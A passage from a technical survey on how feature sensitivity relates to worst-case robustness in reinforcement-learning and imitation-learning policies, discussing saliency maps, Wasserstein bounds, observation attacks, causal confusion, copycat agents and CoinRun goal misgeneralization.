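Q(s,a) is the value of the situation plus the advantage of the action, so a pixel that raises every Q-value equally changes the estimate but doesn't change the action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five ways of finding important pixels in four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. How well a method did depended considerably on whether they scored it by Q-values or by advantages. Korkmaz also uses separate methods to measure the effects of setting one pixel to zero. KMAP measures the loss in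 the policy's own Q-value, and HMAP measures the change in its action probabilities.

Action changes are the easiest to measure, since nobody has to run the policy to the end of an episode. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested how well action changes predict failure, using a robot-arm policy on 30 simulated tasks. The policy receives images from two cameras, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. They split each task into phases and ranked the inputs in each phase twice, once by how much replacing an input changed the immediate action and once by how much it reduced eventual success. Then they replaced the top-ranked inputs and scored each ranking by the loss of success. The ranking by action change scored 0.670, the ranking by success 0.810 and a random ranking 0.278. Action change was therefore a useful but imperfect guide, although the test favors the ranking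 by success because both are based on lost success.

A policy can be highly sensitive to a feature without using it correctly. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), changing a robot's written instruction changed its predicted actions, and random sentences generally changed them most. But the robots still tended to go for the object named in the original instruction.

### Baselines, correlated features and impossible inputs

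Ablation is meant to remove information, but the baseline value that replaces a feature often carries information too. A lane offset of zero means that the car is centred, so zeroing the offset of an off-centre car gives the policy a false, favourable reading. In the product example, replacing a 1 with 0 changes the output by 1, while replacing it with −1 changes the output by 2. Blackening a patch comes close to deleting an object in most Atari games, where the background is nearly black, but it adds a black object to a photograph of a road.

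Kim and Park repeated their analysis with four replacements for the images: an average image, plain grey, a blur and random noise. The rank correlations between the results ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the top three inputs were mostly the same. The choice of replacement therefore affected the exact scores more than it affected which inputs ranked highest. *VLA-Trace* (2026) also uses several replacement styles when it masks parts of a robot's view, because each removes different visual cues.

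When features are correlated, Sobol indices can give conflicting measures of a feature's importance. Suppose a policy u = y₁ never uses y₂, but y₂ always equals y₁. The first-order index of y₂ is 1, because knowing y₂ is enough to predict the output. Its total index is 0, because the output cannot vary once y₁ is fixed. The total index is therefore smaller than the first-order index, which cannot happen when features are independent.

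Beechey and colleagues discuss two ways to handle this. They use *Shapley values*, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed. For the product of two signs at (1, 1), each input gets 0.5. The conditional version fills in hidden features with values that normally accompany the visible ones, so it would split the credit equally between y₁ and y₂, even though the policy never uses y₂. The marginal version fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. It gives y₂ no credit, but it may give the policy combinations of values that don't correspond to any real state, such as a parked car moving at 100 km/h.

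They prefer the conditional version, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. This is a good argument when the aim is to explain ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker when preparing for faults, because a broken speed sensor can read zero while the vehicle is moving. The marginal version also comes closer to measuring what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

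Redundancy can also hide a feature's importance. Kim and Park looked at pairs of inputs where the later one seemed to matter less when the earlier one was present. On average, the later input added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate with the earlier input intact and 8.2 points without it. Some of this gap comes from selecting pairs that showed the pattern, but the pattern held on average when they retested 38 such pairs in new combinations of inputs.

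### Saliency maps and real interventions

A *saliency map* is a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Some methods compute it from gradients, and others by blurring patches or masking objects. A bright patch over an enemy or a ball doesn't establish that the policy has learned to respond to enemies or balls, because the map measures the influence of pixels. An enemy's position determines many pixels at once, and editing only a few of them produces an image that the game would never draw.

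Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three (7%) had additional experimental support. They then tested some explanations of their own by changing the game's state and having the game draw the new image.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through them. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, as if the agent were aiming at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness around the tunnel faded if the bricks moved left and grew if they moved right. This counts against the idea that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, but the map could still be right, since the network may really have been more sensitive to gaps on the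 right.

In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.041 to 0.274. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which a maze player has no good reason to do, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce its rewards most. Another explanation, that enemies became more salient as they came closer, also failed, because moving them nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

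Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got more encouraging results by adding up the saliency of each object and comparing agents on the same images. In Breakout, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks removed nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' score during training and hardly affected the others. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

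Agents trained on a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward still had some saliency on that ball. They also still hit it in some of the trials where they had to choose between the two balls.

These results don't contradict those of Atrey and colleagues, because Beylier and colleagues asked which of several agents depended more on a large object, while Atrey and colleagues tested detailed explanations of what one agent had learned. Comparing agents on the same images also cancels out some effects of an object's size and colour. But 20% saliency on the bricks corresponded to almost no loss of score, so a saliency percentage can't be converted into an expected loss. Saliency maps are useful for choosing which features to test, but testing them requires an intervention.

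The same caution applies to the *attention weights* in newer robot policies. These numbers control how much each part of the input contributes to later calculations, and people often display them as if they were a saliency map. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares them with a score based on interventions for a robot closing a jar. The attention weights were spread over irrelevant background textures, while the interventional score was concentrated on the robot, its gripper and the lid. The paper concludes that the policy still depended somewhat on the background, but attention weights alone can't establish that, because a network can process a region without letting it affect the action. *VLA-Trace* tests this more directly by masking the background and checking whether the robot can still do its task, although the result depends on what replaces the background.

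## When one notion implies the other and when it does not

For very small changes to the input, worst-case loss and sensitivity are closely related, because the slope of the loss determines how much a small change can increase it. The relation weakens as the changes grow, and it does not hold for shifts that bypass the policy's input.

### The slope of the loss

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ,

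ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ

where g·δ multiplies each slope by the change in that input and adds up the results. An attacker who may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε will make g·δ as large as possible. The largest value of g·δ over all changes of norm 1 is, by definition, the *dual norm* of g, written ‖g‖\*. Therefore

worst loss in the ε-ball ≈ ℓ(x) + ε × ‖g‖\*

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attacker. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every input can move by the full ε, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's ordinary length. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the entire change into the steepest input, and the dual norm is the largest absolute slope. With slopes of (2, −1, 0.1) and ε = 0.05, the loss rises by 0.155, 0.112 and 0.100 respectively. The largest single-feature sensitivity determines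 the worst case only under the ℓ1 limit.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to explain why image classifiers become more vulnerable as images get larger. Consider a single neuron with d inputs. Its initial weights are usually random with a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d in size and the absolute weights add up to about √d. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 cuts the effect of each input to a tenth but makes the worst ℓ∞ attack ten times as strong. So a network can become more vulnerable to a change in all pixels even as it becomes less sensitive to each one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for a broad class of untrained networks. They also found it in trained networks, although a strong penalty on the gradient reduced it.

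The expansion also connects adversarial training with sensitivity. If half of the training loss comes from the original inputs and half from attacked copies, then for small ε training amounts to adding a penalty of (ε/2) × ‖g‖\* to the ordinary loss.

For larger changes, the curvature of the loss matters too. If the loss is x², its slope at x = 0 is 0, so the formula predicts no harm, but changing x by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25. In the experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the slope alone predicted the damage from attacks well. However, those experiments used image classifiers, whose mistakes don't affect the next image.

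The gradient in this formula belongs to the loss, whereas feature sensitivity concerns the policy's output. Suppose the output is a single number u and only the observation changes, not the true situation. Then

slope of the loss in a feature = (slope of the loss in u) × (slope of u in the feature)

A policy can react strongly to a feature without increasing the loss if the loss barely depends on the action, but even a weak reaction can increase the loss a lot if the loss depends steeply on the action.

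### Wasserstein balls and gradient penalties

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, extend the result from one input to a whole distribution. They prove that, for a Wasserstein ball of small radius r around the recorded data,

worst-case mean loss = mean loss + r × G + a remainder that shrinks faster than r

where G is a kind of average of ‖g‖\* over the recorded inputs. The theorem requires the loss to be reasonably smooth. The kind of average depends on the *order* of the Wasserstein distance, which sets how heavily long moves count. Suppose the slope is 1 at 99 recorded inputs and 10 at one other.

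| Order | Kind of average | G | Added loss at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest slope | 10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| ∞ | Ordinary mean | 1.09 | 0.011 |

With order ∞, no input may move farther than r, so the adversary cannot concentrate its budget on a few inputs. With order 1, the adversary uses its whole budget to move the input with the steepest slope a distance of 1. The figure of 0.100 therefore depends on the slope staying at 10 over that whole distance.

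Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that the remainder for order 2 is at most h × r², where h limits how fast the gradient can change. If h is 5, the remainder at r = 0.01 is at most 0.0005, compared with a penalty of 0.014. At r = 1, the remainder could be as large as 5, while the penalty is only 1.41. A low gradient penalty is therefore good evidence about small shifts but weak evidence about large ones.

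For order 1, the worst-case mean loss is also at most the mean loss plus r times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, at every radius r. This is the clearest case of low sensitivity implying robustness. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, study when this bound is exact. Roughly, the adversary must be able to find moves along which the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate. The bound can be hard to use in practice because the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute even for some simple convex losses (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024).

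Sensitivity matters more to people who care about rare bad outcomes. For a loss that is a weighted sum of the inputs, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the worst-case value of the average loss over a given fraction of the worst cases. With a Wasserstein distance of order 2 and the worst 1% of cases, the penalty for sensitivity is ten times as large as it is for the overall mean, because the adversary can concentrate its budget on those cases.

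### An adversary between the sensors and the policy

These theorems treat each input separately, but a policy acts repeatedly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, developed the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this situation. Its adversary falsifies what the policy observes but leaves the true state s alone. If B(s) is the set of false states ŝ that the adversary may show the policy in state s, the worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies

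Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) × (expected reward + γ × expected Ṽ(s′))

where the sum runs over the actions a. The adversary's task is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are false observations, so standard methods can find the worst attack when the problem is small.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, in which the adversary may make any state look like any other. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and action 1 does so in states 2 and 3. Without an adversary, the best policy earns 1 at every step and has a value of 100. With an adversary, that policy's value falls to 0, because the adversary can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, since its behaviour doesn't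 depend on what it observes. Here, zero sensitivity removes the loss from the attack but halves the value achieved without an adversary.

The example also has no policy that is best from every starting state under attack. Always taking action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, where the coin toss has a higher value.

Their main theorem limits how much value an attack can take away. It measures the change in a policy's behaviour by the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. A TV of 0 means identical behaviour, and 1 means no overlap at all. The theorem is

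V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ C × (largest TV between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states and permitted observations)

C = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

With γ = 0.99, the bracket is 1 + 0.99/0.0001 = 9,901, so C is 19,802 times the largest absolute reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the largest TV is below about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the TV must be no more than 0.0005 in every state. In the three-state example, the bound is 19,802 and the best policy loses 100. A deterministic policy has a TV of either 0 or 1 for each observation, so the bound either guarantees no loss or exceeds the largest possible loss.

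The bound has to be this large to cover environments where small changes in behaviour can cause large losses. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per step on a mountain road, and false observations raise the chance of a fatal steering command from 0 to 0.001 at every step. The value of the car's policy falls from 100 to about 90.9. This loss of 9.1 is almost half of the bound, which is 19.8. In an empty car park, the same change in steering might not reduce the value at all, but the bound would still be 19.8.

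C doesn't depend on the policy, so training can lower the bound by making the policy less sensitive. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, or *regulariser*, for the largest change in behaviour that a permitted observation can cause. For a policy that outputs an average action plus random noise, the penalty is the squared shift in the average action relative to the variance of the noise. For a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the penalty applies when some permitted observation makes another action's Q-value exceed or come close to the chosen action's.

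They tested the penalty on three simulated walking robots. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Reducing sensitivity therefore improved performance under attack in all three cases, and repeated training runs gave similar results. The true worst-case performance may still be lower than measured, because five attacks cannot cover every permitted observation. Adversarial training performed much worse. When attacks hit half of the training steps, the Hopper agent scored only 174 even without an attack at test time. But that training used a poor attack, which searched for observations that seemed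 to represent bad states rather than ones that would lead to bad actions.

Some versions of the method can also certify an action, which means proving that it will not change under any permitted observation. They use a *convex relaxation* to calculate bounds on the network's outputs over those observations. Zhang and colleagues applied this to four Atari games, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

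The certificate covers actions rather than returns. In Pong, the attack can't change any of the policy's actions, so the game and its score stay the same. In BankHeist, 98.4% of actions are certified, but changing one of the others could lead to screens the certificate never covered, so the score isn't guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the reward is impossible in most reinforcement-learning tasks. Lacking a certificate doesn't show that a policy is weak, since a Pong policy trained without the relaxation had no certified actions and still kept a perfect score of 21 under attack.

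Later work has kept this framework. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also uses the largest total variation distance in each state, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same model of the adversary.

### Reweighting has nothing to do with slopes

All these links concern an adversary who moves inputs, whereas an f-divergence ball only allows the adversary to reweight recorded cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for a bounded loss, a smooth and suitably scaled f-divergence and a small radius r,

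worst-case mean loss ≈ mean loss + √(r × variance of the loss)

This extends the chi-squared result for trips that fail one time in ten. It contains no input gradient, so feature sensitivity and robustness to reweighting can differ by any amount.

If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2π, the loss 1 + sin(kx) has the same distribution whether k is 1 or 100, with a mean of 1 and a variance of ½. Every f-divergence ball therefore gives the same worst case for both values of k. But the steepest slope is k, so a small enough Wasserstein ball adds a hundred times as much loss when k is 100 as when k is 1. When k is 100, an error of about 0.03 in x can raise the loss from 0 to 2.

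A policy can also be insensitive to small changes in its features but still vulnerable to distribution shift. Suppose its loss is 10 in tunnels and 0 everywhere else, and none of the recorded inputs is close to a tunnel entrance. The slope of the loss is then 0 at every recorded input, and small perturbations don't change the loss, but a month with more tunnels still raises the mean loss.

### Does low sensitivity make a policy robust?

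Low feature sensitivity implies robustness to worst-case distribution shift if the shift acts only through observations, the features change one at a time, the old action remains right, and a small change in the action lowers the return only slightly. Under these conditions, the shift changes some features, but the policy's output hardly depends on any of them, so the action and the return hardly change. Each condition can fail, and this argument then no longer holds.

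For low feature sensitivity to imply robustness to a worst-case shift, the shift must act only through observations. Ice changes what a steering command does, even if the camera image stays the same. A policy that always outputs the same command has no sensitivity to any feature, but the car can still slide off the road. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing robustness to false observations with robustness to changed dynamics, since papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for both.

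*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that when the dynamics change, the expected value of the next state can fall by at most the gap between the best and worst state values, multiplied by the total variation distance between the old and new transition probabilities. For the car whose next state is worth 10 if centred and 6 if drifting, raising the probability of drifting by 0.1 lowers the expected value by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The policy affects this limit through the gap in state values, but the formula doesn't include the policy's feature sensitivities.

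Single-feature sensitivity measures the effect of changing one feature at a time, so it can miss the effect of a shift that changes several together. Suppose a controller uses the median of three sensors, which all read 5. If one sensor breaks and gives a different reading, the median is still 5, however large the error. All three single-feature sensitivities are therefore zero at this input. But if fog moves two of the readings to 9, the median also moves to 9.

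The slope formula fails here as well. It predicts no change for any small perturbation, because all three slopes are 0, yet raising two of the readings by 0.1 raises the median by 0.1. The formula holds only where the function is smooth, and a median isn't smooth where readings tie.

This step is valid if it uses the output's steepest slope with respect to each feature over all inputs, not just the slope at the current input, and adds up the effects. For the median, the steepest slope for each sensor is 1, because the output follows whichever sensor has the middle reading. Moving two sensors by 4 each can therefore change the output by at most 8. The actual change is 4, so the bound holds but is loose.

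Spreading a policy's reliance over more sensors can also reduce every single-feature sensitivity without improving the worst case. Let y₁ and y₂ be two measurements of a car's lane offset, and compare these steering rules:

u = −0.9y₁

u = −0.45y₁ − 0.45y₂

The largest single-feature sensitivity is 0.9 for the one-sensor rule and 0.45 for the two-sensor rule. If every reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, however, the worst change in the action is 0.09 for both rules, because both sensors can be wrong in the same direction and 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09. If the errors are independent and random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra sensor reduces the standard deviation of the action from 0.09 to about 0.064. It also helps if the two errors together may not exceed 0.1, because the worst change is then 0.045.

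Insensitivity to a change makes a policy robust to it only if the old action is still right. This condition holds by design in the state-adversarial model, because the adversary never changes the true state. It fails when the world changes in a way that calls for a different action. For example, a driving policy that ignores the road's curvature is perfectly insensitive to it, but drives off the road at a bend.

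Gao and colleagues have an exact result that shows the effect of changing the right answer. A rule predicts y from a weighted sum of inputs with weights β, and its loss is the absolute error. Over a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius r,

worst-case mean error = mean error + r × max(‖β‖\*, 1)

The 1 is there because the adversary may change the correct answer y as well as the inputs. Setting all the weights to 0 removes all sensitivity to the inputs, but the adversary can still add r to the error. Once ‖β‖\* is below 1, reducing it further doesn't lower the penalty. For classification with fixed labels, the adversary can change only the inputs, so the 1 disappears from the formula and setting the weights to 0 removes the penalty.

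The attacks on Walker2d are a good test of whether a small change in the action lowers the return only slightly. Zhang and colleagues first searched for observations that would change the standard policy's action as much as possible. The return fell only from 4,620 to 4,469, about the same as with random noise (4,480). They then searched, under the same limit on the perturbation, for observations that would lead to actions with a low estimated return, and the return fell to 914. The size of the change in the action was therefore a poor guide to how much the return fell. For Humanoid, the two attacks differed much less, with returns of 1,140 and 1,036.

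The system that a policy controls also matters. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far false observations can change the distribution of states that a policy visits. In total variation, the change is at most

γ × L_P × L_π × r / (2(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest permitted perturbation, L_π limits how fast the policy's action distribution changes with its observation, and L_P limits how fast the next-state probabilities change with the action. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 49.5 × L_P × L_π × r. Halving the policy's sensitivity, L_π, halves the limit, but doubling the system's sensitivity to actions, L_P, cancels that reduction. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for small errors that build up over many steps.

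The limit doesn't apply to a deterministic simulator in which every change in the action leads to a different next state. Two different next states don't overlap, however close they are, so no finite L_P exists.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues is a valid version of the argument. In it, the shift affects only observations, not the true state, and all features can change together. Instead of assuming that small changes reduce performance only slightly, the theorem uses the constant C, which is large enough to cover environments where they reduce it a lot.

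### Does robustness require low sensitivity?

When several actions are equally good, a policy can be very sensitive to a feature without losing any return. Suppose a road splits around a lake, and both branches are equally long and safe. A policy could choose between them by whether the brightness of a single pixel is odd or even. Changing that pixel by one brightness step reverses the decision, so the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions before and after the change is 1, but the return stays the same. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is 19,802, while the actual loss is 0.

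A policy can also be robust to one set of shifts and highly sensitive to features that those shifts don't change. For example, a self-driving car that handles every level of road grip in the set may still swerve when sunlight hits its camera.

Robustness to false observations does limit sensitivity where one action is clearly best. Suppose a policy always takes the best action in some state, and every other action has a Q-value at least m lower. If a permitted observation makes the policy take other actions with probability t, the adversary can show it that observation every time it reaches the state. The loss is then at least m × t, which means that

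t ≤ (worst-case loss)/m

In the lane-keeping example, the best action was to turn slightly right, and going straight instead lost 0.5, so m is 0.5. If the policy can lose at most 0.1 in that state under attack, no permitted observation can make it choose another action more than 20% of the time. The limit for the left turn is about 3%, because turning left loses 3.1. As the Q-values of the best two actions get closer, the limit on switching between them rises, and at a tie there is no limit.

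## Features a policy should respond to and features it should ignore

How strongly a policy should respond to a feature depends on whether the feature changes the right action. A car should steer differently when the road bends, but not when a cloud passes over. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this distinction for image classifiers by comparing the network with an *oracle*, an imaginary judge who always knows the right label. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the oracle's doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the oracle's changes. For a policy, the best action takes the place of the label. An engineer cannot judge a policy's sensitivity from the number alone, because 0.9 could be right for lane offset and dangerous for brightness.

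### Braking only when the brake light is on

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict what an expert did from what the expert observed. The policy may come to depend on a *spurious feature*, which predicts the right action in the training data without being a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started braking, so this policy never brakes. The second network has to rely on whether there is a pedestrian in front of the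 car, and it drives well.

This failure is called *causal confusion*, and its typical symptom is that a policy performs worse when given extra information. De Haan and colleagues produced it in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the three Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the scores of policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

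An earlier driving experiment by other researchers showed the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.49 collisions and 2.94 interventions, compared with 3.38 and 1.30 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot (the standard deviations were 5.72 and 2.55), but the policy that received past positions also did worse on distance driven.

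Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the task itself, and keep the one that earns the highest return. In Hopper, this took tens of episodes, compared with about 1,500 for a rival method. The remedy is less convincing for real cars, because the researchers had inserted the spurious feature themselves and knew that a good subset existed.

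### Repeating the last action

A policy can often infer the previous action from two successive images, even if the action isn't printed on the screen. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the tendency to repeat that action the *copycat problem*. Suppose a recording contains 600 frames of a car waiting at a red light, followed by 600 frames of it driving off. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver sets off, an error rate of 0.08%. On the road, it would wait at the light forever, because it responds too much to its last action and too little to the traffic light.

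Wen and colleagues expect the problem whenever the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. To test for it, they trained a network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward relative to the expert, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

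Much of the information about the previous action is also information about the right next action, so deleting all of it would be a mistake. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the previous action from both the policy's internal representation and the correct next action. They penalize the policy when the prediction succeeds, which removes only the information about the previous action that doesn't help to choose the next one. This improved performance on a variety of tasks without further access to the expert or the simulator.

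KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes two shortcuts available to a camera-based driving policy. The car's own speed explains most of its future speed in ordinary driving, so a policy that relies on it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The policy also receives up to three target points along the planned route, and policies tend to follow these even when a point lies off the road. KE:SAI trains the network on perception first, then adds the speed, and adds the target points last. In that last stage, each point is still dropped with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the training samples contain none. This worked better than giving the planner the target points from the start with the same amount of computation.

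Withholding an input doesn't always help, because another may carry the same information. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copies its last velocity command, and when it doesn't receive that command, it relies on the measured velocity instead. Benchmarks may not expose the shortcut either, because policies can get competitive driving scores from the car's own motion and its navigation instructions alone, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes. Other remedies hide the car ahead or the policy's own state during training. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that these require retraining, and proposes a way to audit an already trained planner instead.

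The general remedy is to let the policy act and then ask the expert what the policy should have done in the situations it reached, but this takes a lot of work. Otherwise, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. The paper's examples also include robot policies that ignore their instructions.

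### Missing changes that matter

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the opposite fault with an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They took the class scores from one photograph and the other numbers from a second, and ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first photograph. An attack on a standard network, which cannot run backwards, gave similar results. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which does not push a network to use every relevant feature once a few predict the label well.

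Training for robustness can make this worse. Adversarial training pushes a network to give the same answer everywhere in a norm ball around each training image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) consider a ball that contains an image people would label differently. Using a ball that large trains the network to misclassify that image, while using a smaller one can leave the network sensitive to larger changes that are meaningless. No radius avoids both problems unless the norm matches human judgement of which images are alike, and they prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

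In a test on handwritten digits, researchers changed each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When one of them made the changes by hand, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the images. One network had a mathematical proof that its test-set accuracy would be at least 87% under any change of this size. It agreed with the judges on only 12% of the handmade images and 63% of a set made by an algorithm. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy keeps the original label as the right answer even after a 3 has been changed into a 5.

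With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network agreed with the judges on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while a network adversarially trained for changes of that size agreed on none. Only about a fifth of the algorithm's 100 attempts at that size changed the label, so the sample is small. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because the trade-off was harder to demonstrate in photographs, where no network was yet robust to such large changes.

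### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested it with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

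The score alone can make this behaviour look better than it is, since the coin is often in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy therefore seemed to have learned to go right, while the critic seemed to have learned to value being at the wall. Saliency maps were at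 least as bright on the wall as on the coin, which left open whether the coin mattered too.

In this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

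*2-D Robustness*, a short note from 2019, distinguishes this kind of failure from one where an agent loses its competence in a new situation. The CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to get to the wrong place. More robust skills can make the outcome worse if a policy has the wrong goal.

### Would either notion have caught these failures?

Measuring worst-case performance would have revealed the CoinRun failure if the uncertainty set had included other coin positions. A small norm ball around the training images doesn't include them, because moving a coin changes some pixels a lot. Reweighting the training levels doesn't add them either, because all of those levels have the coin at the right-hand end.

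Reweighting can in principle expose the copycat, because its one mistake is in the recording. But the chi-squared ball of radius 0.04 from the earlier trips example would raise the copycat's error rate from 0.08% to only 0.66%, which would pass most tests. The simplest way to find the fault is to run the policy, since it would get stuck at an ordinary traffic light without any outside shift.

Measuring feature sensitivity would have given useful evidence in both cases. Switching the dashboard light on in an otherwise unchanged image would make the confused policy brake, and removing the coin would leave the CoinRun critic's estimate unchanged. But the tester can recognize these as faults only by knowing that the policy should ignore the light and the critic should respond to the coin. A rule that preferred low sensitivity would treat the critic's insensitivity to the coin as a strength.

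### When ignoring a feature is the best worst-case policy

Both tests depend on knowing what can change. If only some mechanisms can, this knowledge also determines which features are safe to use. Suppose a car has to choose between two lanes and can detect which has less traffic but not which is smoother. Let U be 1 if the left lane is smoother and −1 if the right lane is, and let T be 0.5 if the left lane is emptier and −0.5 if the right lane is. The car earns T + U in the left lane and −(T + U) in the right lane. All combinations of U and T are equally likely. In the training data, lorries always use the smoother lane, so their position reveals U. Elsewhere, the law might require them to use the rougher one.

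| Where the lorries drive | Policy using traffic and lorries | Policy using traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smoother lane | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Either lane, at random | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Always the rougher lane | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The policy that ignores the lorries gets less reward in training but more in the worst case. The relation between traffic and reward is *invariant*, meaning it is the same in every environment, but the relation between lorries and reward varies.

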